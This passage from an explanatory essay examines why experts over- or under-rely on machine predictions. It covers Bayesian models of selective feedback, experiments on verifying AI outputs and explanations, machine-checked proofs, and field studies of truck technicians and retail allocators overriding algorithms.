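| Worse | Above 60% | She becomes certain of one or the other, and may be wrong |

The result in the last row occurs only in a clinic where most patients have the disease. If 70 out of 100 do, a trusted machine of the worse type finds 56 of them and raises only 6 false alarms, which multiplies the doctor's odds in its favour by about 11. Counting the 14 cases it misses would have reversed that shift, but nobody looks for them. If she had begun by trusting her own judgment, she would probably have discovered that the machine was the worse type. Her first impression and the luck of the early cases therefore determine her conclusion.

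The model also covers machines that are neither better nor worse than the doctor but make different mistakes. She should do a biopsy only when both her reading and the machine's are positive if the machine raises alarms readily, and when either is positive if it raises them sparingly. Once she is fairly sure that her machine raises alarms readily, her biopsies therefore check only its alarms, never its negative readings. Any alarm, right or wrong, is more likely to come from a machine that raises them readily, so every biopsy strengthens her belief. If the disease is uncommon enough, she always becomes certain that her machine raises alarms readily, even when it doesn't.

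The hesitant doctor in the second row would look algorithm-averse to her hospital, because she has used a machine that makes better decisions than she does for years and still regularly overrules it. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, an account of the research from the university where de Véricourt and Gurkan work, points out that such a pattern need not come from mistrust of machines. The model shows only that this can happen, not how many of the professionals who overrule machines are in her position.

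### What mistrust changes

Mistrust can enter the model in three ways, and the mildest is a low starting belief in the machine. If the machine is better, a doctor who starts sceptical ends up with the same belief as an enthusiast, though it may take her longer. If the machine is worse and the disease is common, scepticism helps because it makes her more likely to settle on the truth.

She may also give her own reading extra weight in every decision, however well the machine has done. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that the same four long-run patterns still occur, provided she would follow a machine she was sure was better.

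Counting the machine's errors too heavily is more serious. In the example, an error should halve her odds that the machine is the better type. If she cuts them to a third instead, she will end up certain that the better machine is the worse one, which never happens to the unbiased doctor. She makes this mistake once she gives errors more than about 1.5 times their proper weight. Seeing every outcome would not prevent it, because the fault is in how she weighs errors. The same habit protects her against a bad machine. In the clinic where 70% of patients have the disease, a doctor who gives errors 1.6 times their proper weight always ends up rejecting the worse type.

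Whether people overcount errors depends on the situation. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used an AI that displayed a confidence level with each answer. When the AI was overconfident, their general trust in it changed more after a wrong answer (a learning rate of 0.46) than after a right one (0.29). In another condition, it changed more after right answers. The researchers interpret this to mean that people learn most from whichever outcome is most informative, which is what the doctor should do.

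### Whether better reasoning would help

Selective feedback causes these failures only when the doctor also ignores every patient she can't verify. Those patients still provide some evidence about the machine. The doctor is usually right, so a machine that often agrees with her is more likely to be accurate, even if she never learns the truth about a particular patient. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if she makes full use of this evidence, she always identifies the machine's type eventually.

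If 20% of patients have cancer, such a doctor would learn about 80% as fast while trusting the better machine as she would if she saw every outcome. In this example, she would eventually stop hesitating even if she gave unverified patients only a little over half the weight they deserve. But the calculation requires her to know her own accuracy and the rate of cancer, and to know that her errors are independent of the machine's. If both misread the same kind of shadow, their agreement is much weaker evidence than she thinks. Seeing every outcome also restores learning and requires less of her.

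She could instead do an occasional extra biopsy to learn about the machine. That would be hard to defend to the patient, and a related model suggests that even an expert who is willing to experiment may not do it enough. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) considers decision makers, such as a central bank setting interest rates, who learn from data that their own actions generate. They value information and experiment when they judge it worthwhile, but if they start out confident enough in certain wrong beliefs, they are almost sure to stay near them. For example, a bank may misjudge both how strongly interest rates affect inflation and how much inflation to expect at a given rate, and the two mistakes may cancel at the rate it sets. Its forecasts are then right on average, so it has little reason to try a different rate.

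Bayesian reasoning also depends on what the user first assumes about the tool. *2-Step Agent* (2026) simulates a user who updates perfectly on a tool's predictions to learn how well a treatment works. When she started with certain mistaken assumptions about the tool, she chose worse treatments than she would have without it.

### How slowly complete feedback teaches

Now suppose the expert learns every outcome. She is right 85% of the time and the machine 90%, and their errors are independent. She counts how often each is right over 20 cases.

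Suppose a machine is right in 90% of cases and an expert in 85%, and their errors are independent. She can learn which of them is better only from cases where exactly one is right. The machine alone is right in 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% of cases, and the expert alone in 0.85 × 0.10 = 8.5%. In 20 cases, she should therefore expect 2.7 where only the machine is right and 1.7 where only she is, a lead of one case for the machine. The variance of the difference is 0.135 + 0.085 − 0.05² = 0.2175 per case, or 4.35 over 20 cases, so the lead has a standard deviation of about 2.1. The exact probability of a tie is 17%, and the probability that the expert comes out ahead is 23%, so about 40% of the time she would find no reason in her own records to prefer the better machine.

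A paired test, which compares the two on the same cases, can show how many cases she would need. At the usual 5% level, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark (80% power), the true gap must be a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Hence:

cases needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2175 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

An expert with ten cases a week would need about 16 months, and one with a single case a month would need 57 years. Very rare failures are even harder to detect. About 150 cases would be enough if the machine were right every time the expert was and in another 5% of cases, because nearly all the noise comes from cases where only one of them is wrong.

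The doctor in the biopsy model would learn faster if she saw every outcome. She would then need about 80 patients on average to go from 50% to 95% sure that she has the better machine. The number is that low only because she knows in advance that the machine is right either 90% or 80% of the time, while someone with a new machine can't narrow its accuracy to a few possibilities beforehand.

These figures may help explain why, as Grove and Meehl report, experts' experience made little or no difference to how they compared with formulas across 136 studies. If the outcomes an expert sees over her career are patchy and noisy, they may not teach her much about her own accuracy or anyone else's.

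### The broken leg

The doctor in the model uses the machine's accuracy to decide whom to follow, but an expert can also have a reason to overrule the machine that is unrelated to its average accuracy. In the standard example, from Meehl's 1954 book, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the prediction. This wouldn't mean the formula was faulty, since broken legs are too rare to have been among its inputs.

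This argument is narrower than the one many experts make. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. He thought the causes in the delinquent's own life made the outcome certain one way or the other, so someone who knew them all could predict it perfectly. That would justify overruling the formula for anybody the expert knew well. But nobody knows all the causes, and most of what an expert knows about a person is less decisive than a broken leg. Anyone can confirm the fracture, and there is little doubt about how it will affect an evening out. An impression that a prisoner has reformed is harder to confirm and a less reliable guide to what he will do.

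Meehl thought that experts see too many broken legs. With Robyn Dawes and David Faust, he argued in 1989 that experts who are free to overrule a formula reverse more of its correct predictions than its wrong ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases are real broken legs, where the machine is always wrong, and that it is right in 90% of the rest. An expert who overrules it in only those 10 cases gains 10 correct decisions. If she also thinks she sees a broken leg in 30 ordinary cases, she spoils 27 correct predictions and fixes 3, which leaves her with 14 fewer correct decisions than if she had never overruled the machine. To come out ahead, she can make at most 12 such mistakes in the 990 ordinary cases. The limit is higher if missing a real broken leg is much worse than an ordinary error.

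The older studies are consistent with this but don't prove it. Grove and Meehl describe one from 1943 in which college counsellors predicted students' grades. The formula used only an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors had the same information, plus more tests, an eight-page form about each student and an interview, but were only about as accurate as the formula for women and significantly less accurate for men. Across all 136 studies, extra information seldom made experts more accurate than the formula, and the few studies in which they did better had no obvious feature in common. But in studies like the 1943 one, experts predicted every case themselves. An expert who nearly always follows the formula and overrides it only for a fracture could well improve on it.

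### Telling a good override from aversion

Counting how often a professional overrides a machine's recommendation cannot establish whether she is algorithm-averse. She may have known an important fact that the machine did not take into account, or wrongly believed she did. She may never have had the feedback to learn that the machine is better. She may also be protecting her reputation. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models workers who know whether they are better or worse than an algorithm and an employer who does not. In the model, weaker workers overrule the algorithm to appear more skilled, even though they know it is more accurate, because following it can look like a lack of skill.

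To separate these explanations, a hospital or firm first needs to record the expert's own decision before she sees the machine's. Otherwise it can't tell what she contributed. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves a strong version of this. If two parties repeatedly choose between options and one always sees the other's choice first, no test that scores the results can identify which of them is better informed, even with only two options.

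The expert should also write down her reason for each override before she knows the outcome. A colleague can then check whether the reason was true and whether the machine already had that information. This works for "the sensor was replaced this morning" but not for "it didn't look right". A reason like the second may still reflect real skill, but only a long record of results could show it.

That record has to include outcomes that would normally stay unknown because of her decisions. If she overrules the machine by not doing a biopsy, nobody finds out who was right, so the hospital has to follow up a random sample of those patients in some other way. When the decision is yes or no and both kinds of error are equally bad, her overrides help if the machine was wrong in more than half of them. If the true figure is 60%, the hospital needs nearly 200 overrides with known outcomes to have an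 80% chance of showing that it is above half.

An expert whose overrides do harm is averse to machines only if she also overrules the machine more often than she overrules an equally accurate colleague. If she does, the hospital should look at which outcomes she has seen from each, because she may have spent years seeing laboratory results reveal the machine's false alarms without ever hearing about the patients it correctly sent home.

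## Experiments on checking a single output

An expert who can test an output before acting on it can decide whether to use it without seeing hundreds of past cases. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an extreme example. A person who labels images correctly 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. She would ignore the AI if she judged it by its track record alone, but she can always tell whether its answer is right. She accepts its right answers and labels the rest herself, so her accuracy rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

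She also has to check ten answers to find each good one, so the gain is worthwhile only if checking takes very little effort. Several experiments have varied that effort, mostly by changing what people see alongside the machine's answer.

### Explanations that let a person verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out and draws the route. A person can check whether the route crosses a wall much faster than they could solve the maze. Now suppose an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and lists his age and previous convictions as the main reasons. The judge learns how the model reached its prediction but can't use the list to confirm it, because the outcome lies in the future and depends partly on chance.

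Highlighting part of a source can be enough to check the answer to one question but not another. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't show whether the critic liked the film, because the review may end by calling it terrible.

Even in a maze, checking the AI's route may not settle the question. A route that crosses a wall is wrong, but that doesn't show that the maze has no way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them is little help without the shortest routes to the other two. Similarly, when a program proposes a bracket, an engineer can test whether it carries the load much more easily than whether a lighter one would also carry it.

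*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known evidence that explanations can mislead. Its 1,626 participants, recruited online, judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases from the review or a short written argument for the answer to the logic question.

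On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights supporting its answer were right 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people did slightly better with an explanation when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easy to spot.

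Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments, including some of these. In the five where they judge that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people working with the AI beat both the AI alone and people alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had also worked. The curves that made little difference to the bicycle-hire forecasters would belong with the 24, since they described how the model worked without showing whether a forecast was right.

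The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were published. In many of the 24 experiments, the AI was also much better at the task than its users. In one study of fake hotel reviews that Bansal and colleagues cite, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people would have struggled to improve on the AI whatever explanation it gave. An experiment that varies the effort of checking within a single task gives better evidence.

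### When a check is worth its cost

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the route it displayed crossed a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

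In small mazes, highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference to over-reliance, because people could solve these mazes easily anyway. Highlighting reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50, and the result for medium-sized mazes was inconclusive. When the route was given as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people had to trace it themselves, and over-reliance was about as high as with no explanation. Over-reliance also fell when a right answer paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent. People therefore seem to check more when checking is easier or when a mistake costs them more, so over-reliance looks less like a fixed habit.

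In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. But a system can mark a mistake this way only if it has already detected the mistake, in which case it could withhold the answer instead. This version shows that people reject answers they know to be wrong, which is much easier than finding the mistake.

The same considerations give a rule for when someone ought to check. A check is worth making when:

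chance of an error × loss from an error × share of errors the check catches > cost of the check

Suppose a model's stress estimate for a machine part is wrong 1% of the time, using a wrong estimate costs $200,000, and a $500 test catches 90% of errors. On average, the test prevents 1% × $200,000 × 90% = $1,800 of losses, so it is well worth running. It would not be worth $500 if the model's error rate were below about 0.28%, or if the error rate were still 1% but the test caught only a fifth of errors, which would prevent just $400 of losses.

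A fuller calculation includes the cost of redoing work that fails the check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who hands a task to an AI, decides how thoroughly to verify the result and redoes the work if she finds an error. If redoing the estimate by hand costs $10,000, replacing the wrong estimates that the test catches adds 0.9% × $10,000 = $90 to the test's average cost. False alarms, which the simple rule ignores, can cost more. If the test rejects 5% of correct estimates, replacing those adds another $495, about as much as the test itself. After these costs, the test still saves about $715 on average.

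An expert who refuses to use unchecked estimates chooses instead between testing the model's estimate and doing the work by hand. Testing costs $500, replacing rejected estimates costs $585 on average, and the errors that the test misses cost another $200, for a total of $1,285. Doing the work by hand costs $10,000, even if she makes no errors. So a cheap check is worth far more to someone who would otherwise ignore the machine than to someone who would otherwise accept its output.

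The person who checks an output may not be the one who benefits. If an engineer would have to stay late to run the test but her employer bears any loss, she has reason to check less often than her employer would like. Professional liability could instead make her check even when the expected saving is small.

### Source documents, explanations and web search

More recent experiments have tested the kinds of support that AI products offer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 online participants tables of facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Participants judged whether each of 15 entries was correct, and on average 30% were wrong. One wrong entry placed a study of grouse in Scotland in Alberta. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and another saw an explanation by a language model.

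| Support | Seconds per entry | Entries accepted | Correct judgements | Errors caught | Correct entries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 71.5% | 85.7% | About 74% | About 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 64.7% | 83.1% | About 81% | About 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 86.5% | 80.8% | About 40% | About 2% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the acceptance and accuracy figures, given that 30% of the entries were wrong. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, so a firm that looked only at accuracy and speed might choose the explanations. But participants who saw the explanations caught only about half as many errors as those who saw the passages. They also had more trust in the AI that had filled in the table.

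This was a harsh test of explanations. The researchers had instructed the language model to justify each entry, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes argued against them anyway. But participants read that a different AI would check the entry and explain why it thought the entry was correct or not, so they had good reason to treat the explanation as an independent check. A model that set out the evidence for and against each entry might have misled them less.

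The passages also led people to reject more correct entries than the explanations did, which matters more when the machine is accurate. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 entries were wrong and people caught errors and rejected correct entries at the same rates as before. They would catch 8 errors and reject 157 correct entries with the passages, compared with 4 and 19 with the explanations. People would probably be less suspicious if errors were that rare, but the example shows how checking can produce under-reliance. A user who has to replace 157 correct entries to remove 8 wrong ones may reasonably prefer to check less.

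Irons and colleagues left out articles for which participants had not opened enough of the supporting material, so the results show how well people check but not how often they would choose to. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured how often people check by recording which websites they visited. Their 199 participants answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, open a web search with one click or use any other source.

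Eighty-two people consulted websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether someone checked depended mainly on the person and very little on the question. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. They were also more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer. This helped when the answer was wrong, but they also rejected correct answers. Even with access to web search, people still relied on the chatbot too much in some cases and too little in others.

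Visiting more of these websites did not predict greater accuracy either, but the questions made web search an unusually poor check. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from search results. Asked which animals other than primates were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror, the chatbot wrongly answered elephants, as many websites do. A study had shown it in dolphins five years earlier. Someone who checked one website could easily have found the same mistake.

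The people who never checked may also have been making a sensible choice. A correct answer earned them £0.10. Even if they had known that the chatbot was wrong half the time, a perfect check would have earned them only £0.05 more on average, the pay for about 14 seconds of work at the study's rate of £12.50 an hour. They had much less reason to check than a doctor or engineer would have.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI answers that may be wrong. Citing sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase it. General warnings that an AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined whether people checked the answers. If people reject more wrong answers after a warning, they may have checked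 them or may have become more suspicious of every answer.

### A machine that sometimes gives no answer

A machine that can tell when it is likely to be wrong could reduce the need for checking by giving no answer in those cases. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to such a machine. In their experiment, 455 people each made eight personal finance decisions, choosing an option before seeing the AI's response. The AI always gave advice to some participants, but gave others none on two of the middle decisions.

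All participants received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often they switched to the recommended option. They defined experts as the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest.

| Participants | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes gave none |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

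This is one of the few results that bear on under-reliance. The advice was always sound, and the researchers chose at random when to withhold it, so withholding some did not make the rest better. Self-rated experts still accepted more of the advice they received when the AI sometimes gave none. Among those who had first chosen a poor option, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session if the AI always gave advice, but did not fall if it sometimes withheld it.

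Wolczynski and colleagues think experts tire of comparing every recommendation with their own judgement. Experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance. The comparison group may also have found the AI irritating. Where the other group got no advice, this group got two recommendations to switch to another option, even when their first choice was just as good. The researchers found no sign that more disagreement led to lower acceptance, but they had only 115 self-rated experts across both groups, so they could easily have missed an effect.

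The participants may not have been experts. Their self-ratings predicted how they responded to abstention, but their accuracy did not, so the result is more relevant to overconfidence than to professional skill. Participants also could not check the advice and never learned whether it was right, so the experiment can't show whether abstention improves on a good check or could replace one.

### What remains untested about experts

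Most of these experiments were about why laypeople accept wrong answers, not why professionals give little weight to good advice. None gave professionals a machine that outperformed them at their own work, varied how easily they could check its output, and counted the correct outputs they rejected. The claim that experts would stop discounting machines if they could check them is therefore plausible but largely untested.

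Being able to check a model's output may make experts less averse to using it. A quick test can give a sceptical engineer grounds for accepting an estimate without trusting the model, and may save her a great deal of work. But if she is overconfident, she may see no need to run the test. Suppose she disagrees with the model and feels 95% sure that she is right, but people in her position are right only 70% of the time. She will expect a test to prove her wrong 5% of the time, when it would do so 30% of the time. Making the test easier to run would help, but so would showing her how often she had been wrong in such disagreements.

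Experts may also check a machine's output against their own first impression. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The experts gave inaccurate AI estimates more weight when these matched their own initial errors. An expert who accepts a machine's output only when it agrees with her will keep the errors she shares with the machine and reject the outputs that could have corrected her.

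Even when a strong check is available, experts may use a weaker one. In O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, 527 researchers described how they had judged an AI tool's output on one programming task. Just over half (52.8%) mentioned running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. A program can run without crashing and still apply the wrong statistical formula. The researchers' confidence in their ability to judge the output was not reliably related to how they had checked it, but was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. The researchers answered from memory, and some may have done more than they wrote down.

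Researchers could test the effect of checking directly by giving structural engineers stress estimates from a model that is more accurate than they are. Half the engineers would also get a quick, independent way to check each estimate. The researchers would count the correct estimates each group rejected and the wrong ones it accepted. If some engineers in each group believed the estimates came from a colleague, the experiment would also show whether being able to check reduces distrust of machines in particular or makes people more open to all advice.

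### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proof comes closest to complete verifiability. A person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker, the most widely discussed being Lean, tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A mathematician can then find out whether the proof is valid without following it or trusting its author. As with the maze, the check works in one direction. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, but if Lean rejects it, the statement may still be true.

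On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). When a manuscript came without proof code that a computer could check, readers had to work through the argument themselves or wait for someone to formalise it.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and undermined two others that relied on a related construction. If someone had formalised the whole argument, a proof checker would have rejected the invalid step. Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that counts only the errors found in the first day.

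The same report describes objections unrelated to errors, made in a statement by a group of professional mathematicians who want to protect their subject from AI. They complained that nobody in mathematics had asked for this work, and called the release of so many papers at once a show of power. They urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, reposted the statement. OpenAI replied that it welcomed scrutiny and would correct mistakes or withdraw papers it couldn't fix.

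Checking a proof doesn't resolve these objections, since a proof can be valid without helping anyone understand why the theorem is true. The objections also aren't algorithm aversion as defined here, because a mathematician can accept that a theorem is true and still refuse to work with the company whose model proved it. One group's statement can't establish how most mathematicians treat machine-checked proofs. But it suggests that experts may resist a machine even when they can verify its output, because they want something from the work besides correct answers.

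Someone also has to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Take the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose an AI formalises it as "for every number N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 2". It's easy to miss that this allows p and q to be the same number, so any prime larger than N, paired with itself, satisfies it. The proof takes a few lines and Lean accepts it, but it establishes nothing about twin primes.

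Besides the three withdrawals, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts, and the changes included corrected statements and clearer assumptions as well as repairs to proofs. A proof checker finds gaps in a proof, but it can't detect that a provable statement is the wrong one. Similarly, formal proofs about software cover only the properties that someone has written down.

Reading the statement usually takes far less work than reading the proof, though it can still require an expert. She has to look up the definitions in the statement, since a mistake in one can change the meaning of the theorem. She also has to check that the code doesn't assume an unproved result as an extra axiom, which takes seconds because Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on. Deciding whether a new definition captures the intended idea may take her much longer, and she has to use her own knowledge of the subject to do it.

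## What professionals do with deployed tools

When a firm gives its staff a prediction tool and lets them overrule it, its records cover months or years of ordinary decisions with real money at stake. Researchers have used these records to find out how often professionals follow the tool and, in a few cases, whether their overrides helped.

### Truck technicians and breakdown alerts

*Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024) concerns about 700 heavy trucks belonging to a US company that makes and distributes consumer goods. A typical technician is responsible for 30 to 60 trucks and decides which engines to repair. Each truck produces about 4,000 sensor measurements and 10 fault codes a day. Technicians don't have time to read all of this data, and they say a great many of the fault codes are false alarms.

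In March 2020 the company bought a tool that scans these data and sends an alert when a component is likely to fail. The researchers call it PredictFix. It uses only data that the technicians could already look up. It leaves out the cost of a repair, so it predicts breakdowns without recommending what to do about them. Managers labelled each kind of alert high or medium severity.

High-severity alerts preceded 21.4% of breakdowns and appeared in only 2.3% of truck-weeks (one truck over one week) without a breakdown. But breakdowns are rare, so most alerts were false alarms. At the fleet's breakdown rate of about 1.7% a week, 10,000 truck-weeks would include about 174 breakdowns, 37 of them preceded by an alert, and another 226 alerts with no breakdown. About one alert in seven would come before a breakdown.

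Technicians repaired the engine in 36.6% of the weeks with a high-severity alert, but they would have done some of those repairs anyway. To estimate how many, the researchers trained a second model to reproduce the alerts from the sensor data, and ran it on the six months before the tool arrived. In weeks when an alert would have appeared, technicians were already 8.3 percentage points more likely to do a repair than in the week before. Once they had the tool, the increase was 26.3 points. The 18-point difference is the estimated effect of the alert, beyond the technicians' own reading of the same data. For medium-severity alerts, which predicted breakdowns less well, the effect was only 5 points.

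Nearly two-thirds of high-severity alerts led to no repair that week, but algorithm aversion may not be the reason. Harris and Yellen estimate that a repair cost on average about 11.5% as much as a breakdown, allowing for its effect on later weeks. A one-in-seven risk of breakdown is only slightly more than enough to justify a repair at that cost, so a technician whose workshop was full or short of parts could sensibly wait. The true risk was probably higher, since repairs will have prevented some breakdowns.

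### Separating beliefs from costs

The tool made no obvious difference to truck repairs or breakdowns. Technicians repaired 10.8% of trucks in an average week before the tool was introduced and 10.5% afterwards, while breakdowns rose from 1.4% to 1.7%. Neither change was statistically significant, though the data are compatible with breakdowns rising by as much as 50%.

The pandemic makes this comparison hard to interpret. The earlier records run from September 2019 to March 2020 and the later ones from March 2021 to November 2022. In the later period, labour and parts for a repair cost $128 more on average, a rise of about 21%, and workshops had 12% more open jobs per truck. Technicians facing higher costs should do fewer repairs, whatever they think of the tool. The researchers therefore built a model of the repair decision that estimates costs and beliefs separately. At its simplest, a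 technician does a repair when:

perceived chance of a breakdown > cost of the repair ÷ cost of a breakdown

If a repair costs $600 and a breakdown $5,000, she should repair any truck that she thinks has more than a 12% chance of breaking down. A repair also affects later weeks, because a repaired truck starts the next week in better condition. The full, dynamic model includes this:

chance of a repair = Λ(θ × (perceived risk − cost ratio) + later benefit)

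Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θ is larger when decisions depend less on costs that the researchers can't see, such as a missing part. They estimate the later benefit from how much a repair this week reduces the chance of another repair next week.

The researchers can't observe how risky a technician thinks an engine is, so they have to infer it from her choices. A busy workshop makes a repair more costly but doesn't make the engine any safer, so they can estimate costs from how repairs vary with workshop conditions. They can estimate her beliefs about risk from how repairs vary with the sensor data, since an odd pressure reading suggests a riskier engine but doesn't make the workshop busier. The researchers fitted the model to each period separately, then compared each set of beliefs with the actual breakdowns.

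The researchers compared truck-weeks that ended in a breakdown with ones that didn't, and measured how often technicians believed the risk was higher in the week that ended in a breakdown. Guessing would score 0.5. Technicians scored 0.598 before they had the tool and 0.704 with it, while a machine-learning model that the researchers trained on the same data scored 0.779.

To put a value on this, they simulated repairs at the earlier period's costs, first with the old beliefs and then with the new ones. The share of truck-weeks with a mistaken decision fell from 4.3% to 1.5%. Maintenance costs fell by $240 per truck per year if a breakdown costs $5,000, or $480 if it costs $10,000. With a $5,000 breakdown cost, perfect use of the data would have saved another $43, so the tool delivered about 85% of the possible saving. An earlier version of the study, in Yellen's *Essays in Industrial Organization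 and Labor Economics*, used a different estimation method and estimated this share at 79%.

The saving came entirely from fewer repairs. Repair costs fell by about $300 per truck, while breakdown costs rose by about $60. Managers had bought the tool to identify trucks at risk of breaking down, but it helped more by showing technicians which trucks they could leave alone. Without it, technicians sometimes overestimated the risk by ten percentage points or more and did expensive, unnecessary repairs. Harris and Yellen also suggest that the absence of an alert could give a technician "cover" if a truck she left alone broke down. If so, some of the change in behaviour would be due to less fear of blame rather than better predictions.

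Radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI that read the same X-rays they did. The truck technicians also had access to the same data as their tool, but they can't have taken in thousands of readings a day, so they probably learned something new from its alerts. This may be why the tool helped them more.

To separate beliefs from costs, the researchers assume that technicians have no private information about the risk of a breakdown, and their estimates depend on this assumption. They argue that the sensor data are rich enough to leave little out. But a driver may mention a strange noise, and a technician who gets an alert about a coolant leak may go and look for one. In the model, she can only repair the truck or leave it. If she finds no leak and leaves it, the researchers would interpret her decision as a response to the alert and to costs, even though she checked the prediction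 and found it wrong. The study therefore can't show how much technicians' own knowledge adds, or whether they follow alerts more readily when they can check them.

There was also no comparison fleet without the tool, so if technicians became better at predicting breakdowns for some other reason between 2019 and 2022, the model's estimate of the tool's effect would include that improvement.

### Allocators who preferred the opaque model

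At Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compares how allocators used two algorithms, both described in MIT Sloan's account of the experiment, Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. For half the decisions, the recommendation was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, it came from a learned model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. Allocators found the learned model much harder to understand.

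Allocators accepted more recommendations from the model they couldn't follow than from the simple average. DeStefano and colleagues report that the two algorithms performed about equally well, so a difference in performance doesn't fully explain the preference. Where the two performed similarly, overruling the simple average led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue.

The researchers interviewed 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions, and concluded that there were two explanations. The first was "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people overrule an algorithm because they think they understand the process better than they do. Suppose a shop sold 4, 5 and then 12 handbags, and the average recommends sending more than usual. An allocator can see that last week's 12 caused this, decide that a coach party must have bought them, and send fewer. She cannot see what caused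 the learned model's recommendation, so she cannot explain it away like this. The second explanation was that allocators knew respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the learned model, and took this as a reason to trust it.

But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that allocators overruled the average more often because they could understand it. A three-week average ignores next week's holiday. An allocator who sees this, and knows that the learned model does account for the holiday, has a good reason to overrule the average more often. This explanation doesn't require allocators to be overconfident, but it doesn't easily explain why their overrides made results worse, unless they overcorrected for real omissions. DeStefano et al. attribute the result to the combination of colleagues' involvement and the model's opacity, but the involvement might have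 been enough by itself, and interviews with so few people can't separate the two.

A cleaner test would give everyone the learned model, explain it to half of them, and tell half of each group that colleagues had helped build it. In the bicycle-hire experiment, where all participants had the same model, showing how it worked made little difference to whether they chose it. But those participants were not professionals and had less experience to draw on when constructing explanations.

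Whichever explanation is right, allocators couldn't check a recommendation by understanding the formula, because only the following weeks' sales could show whether it was good.

### Overrides scored against outcomes

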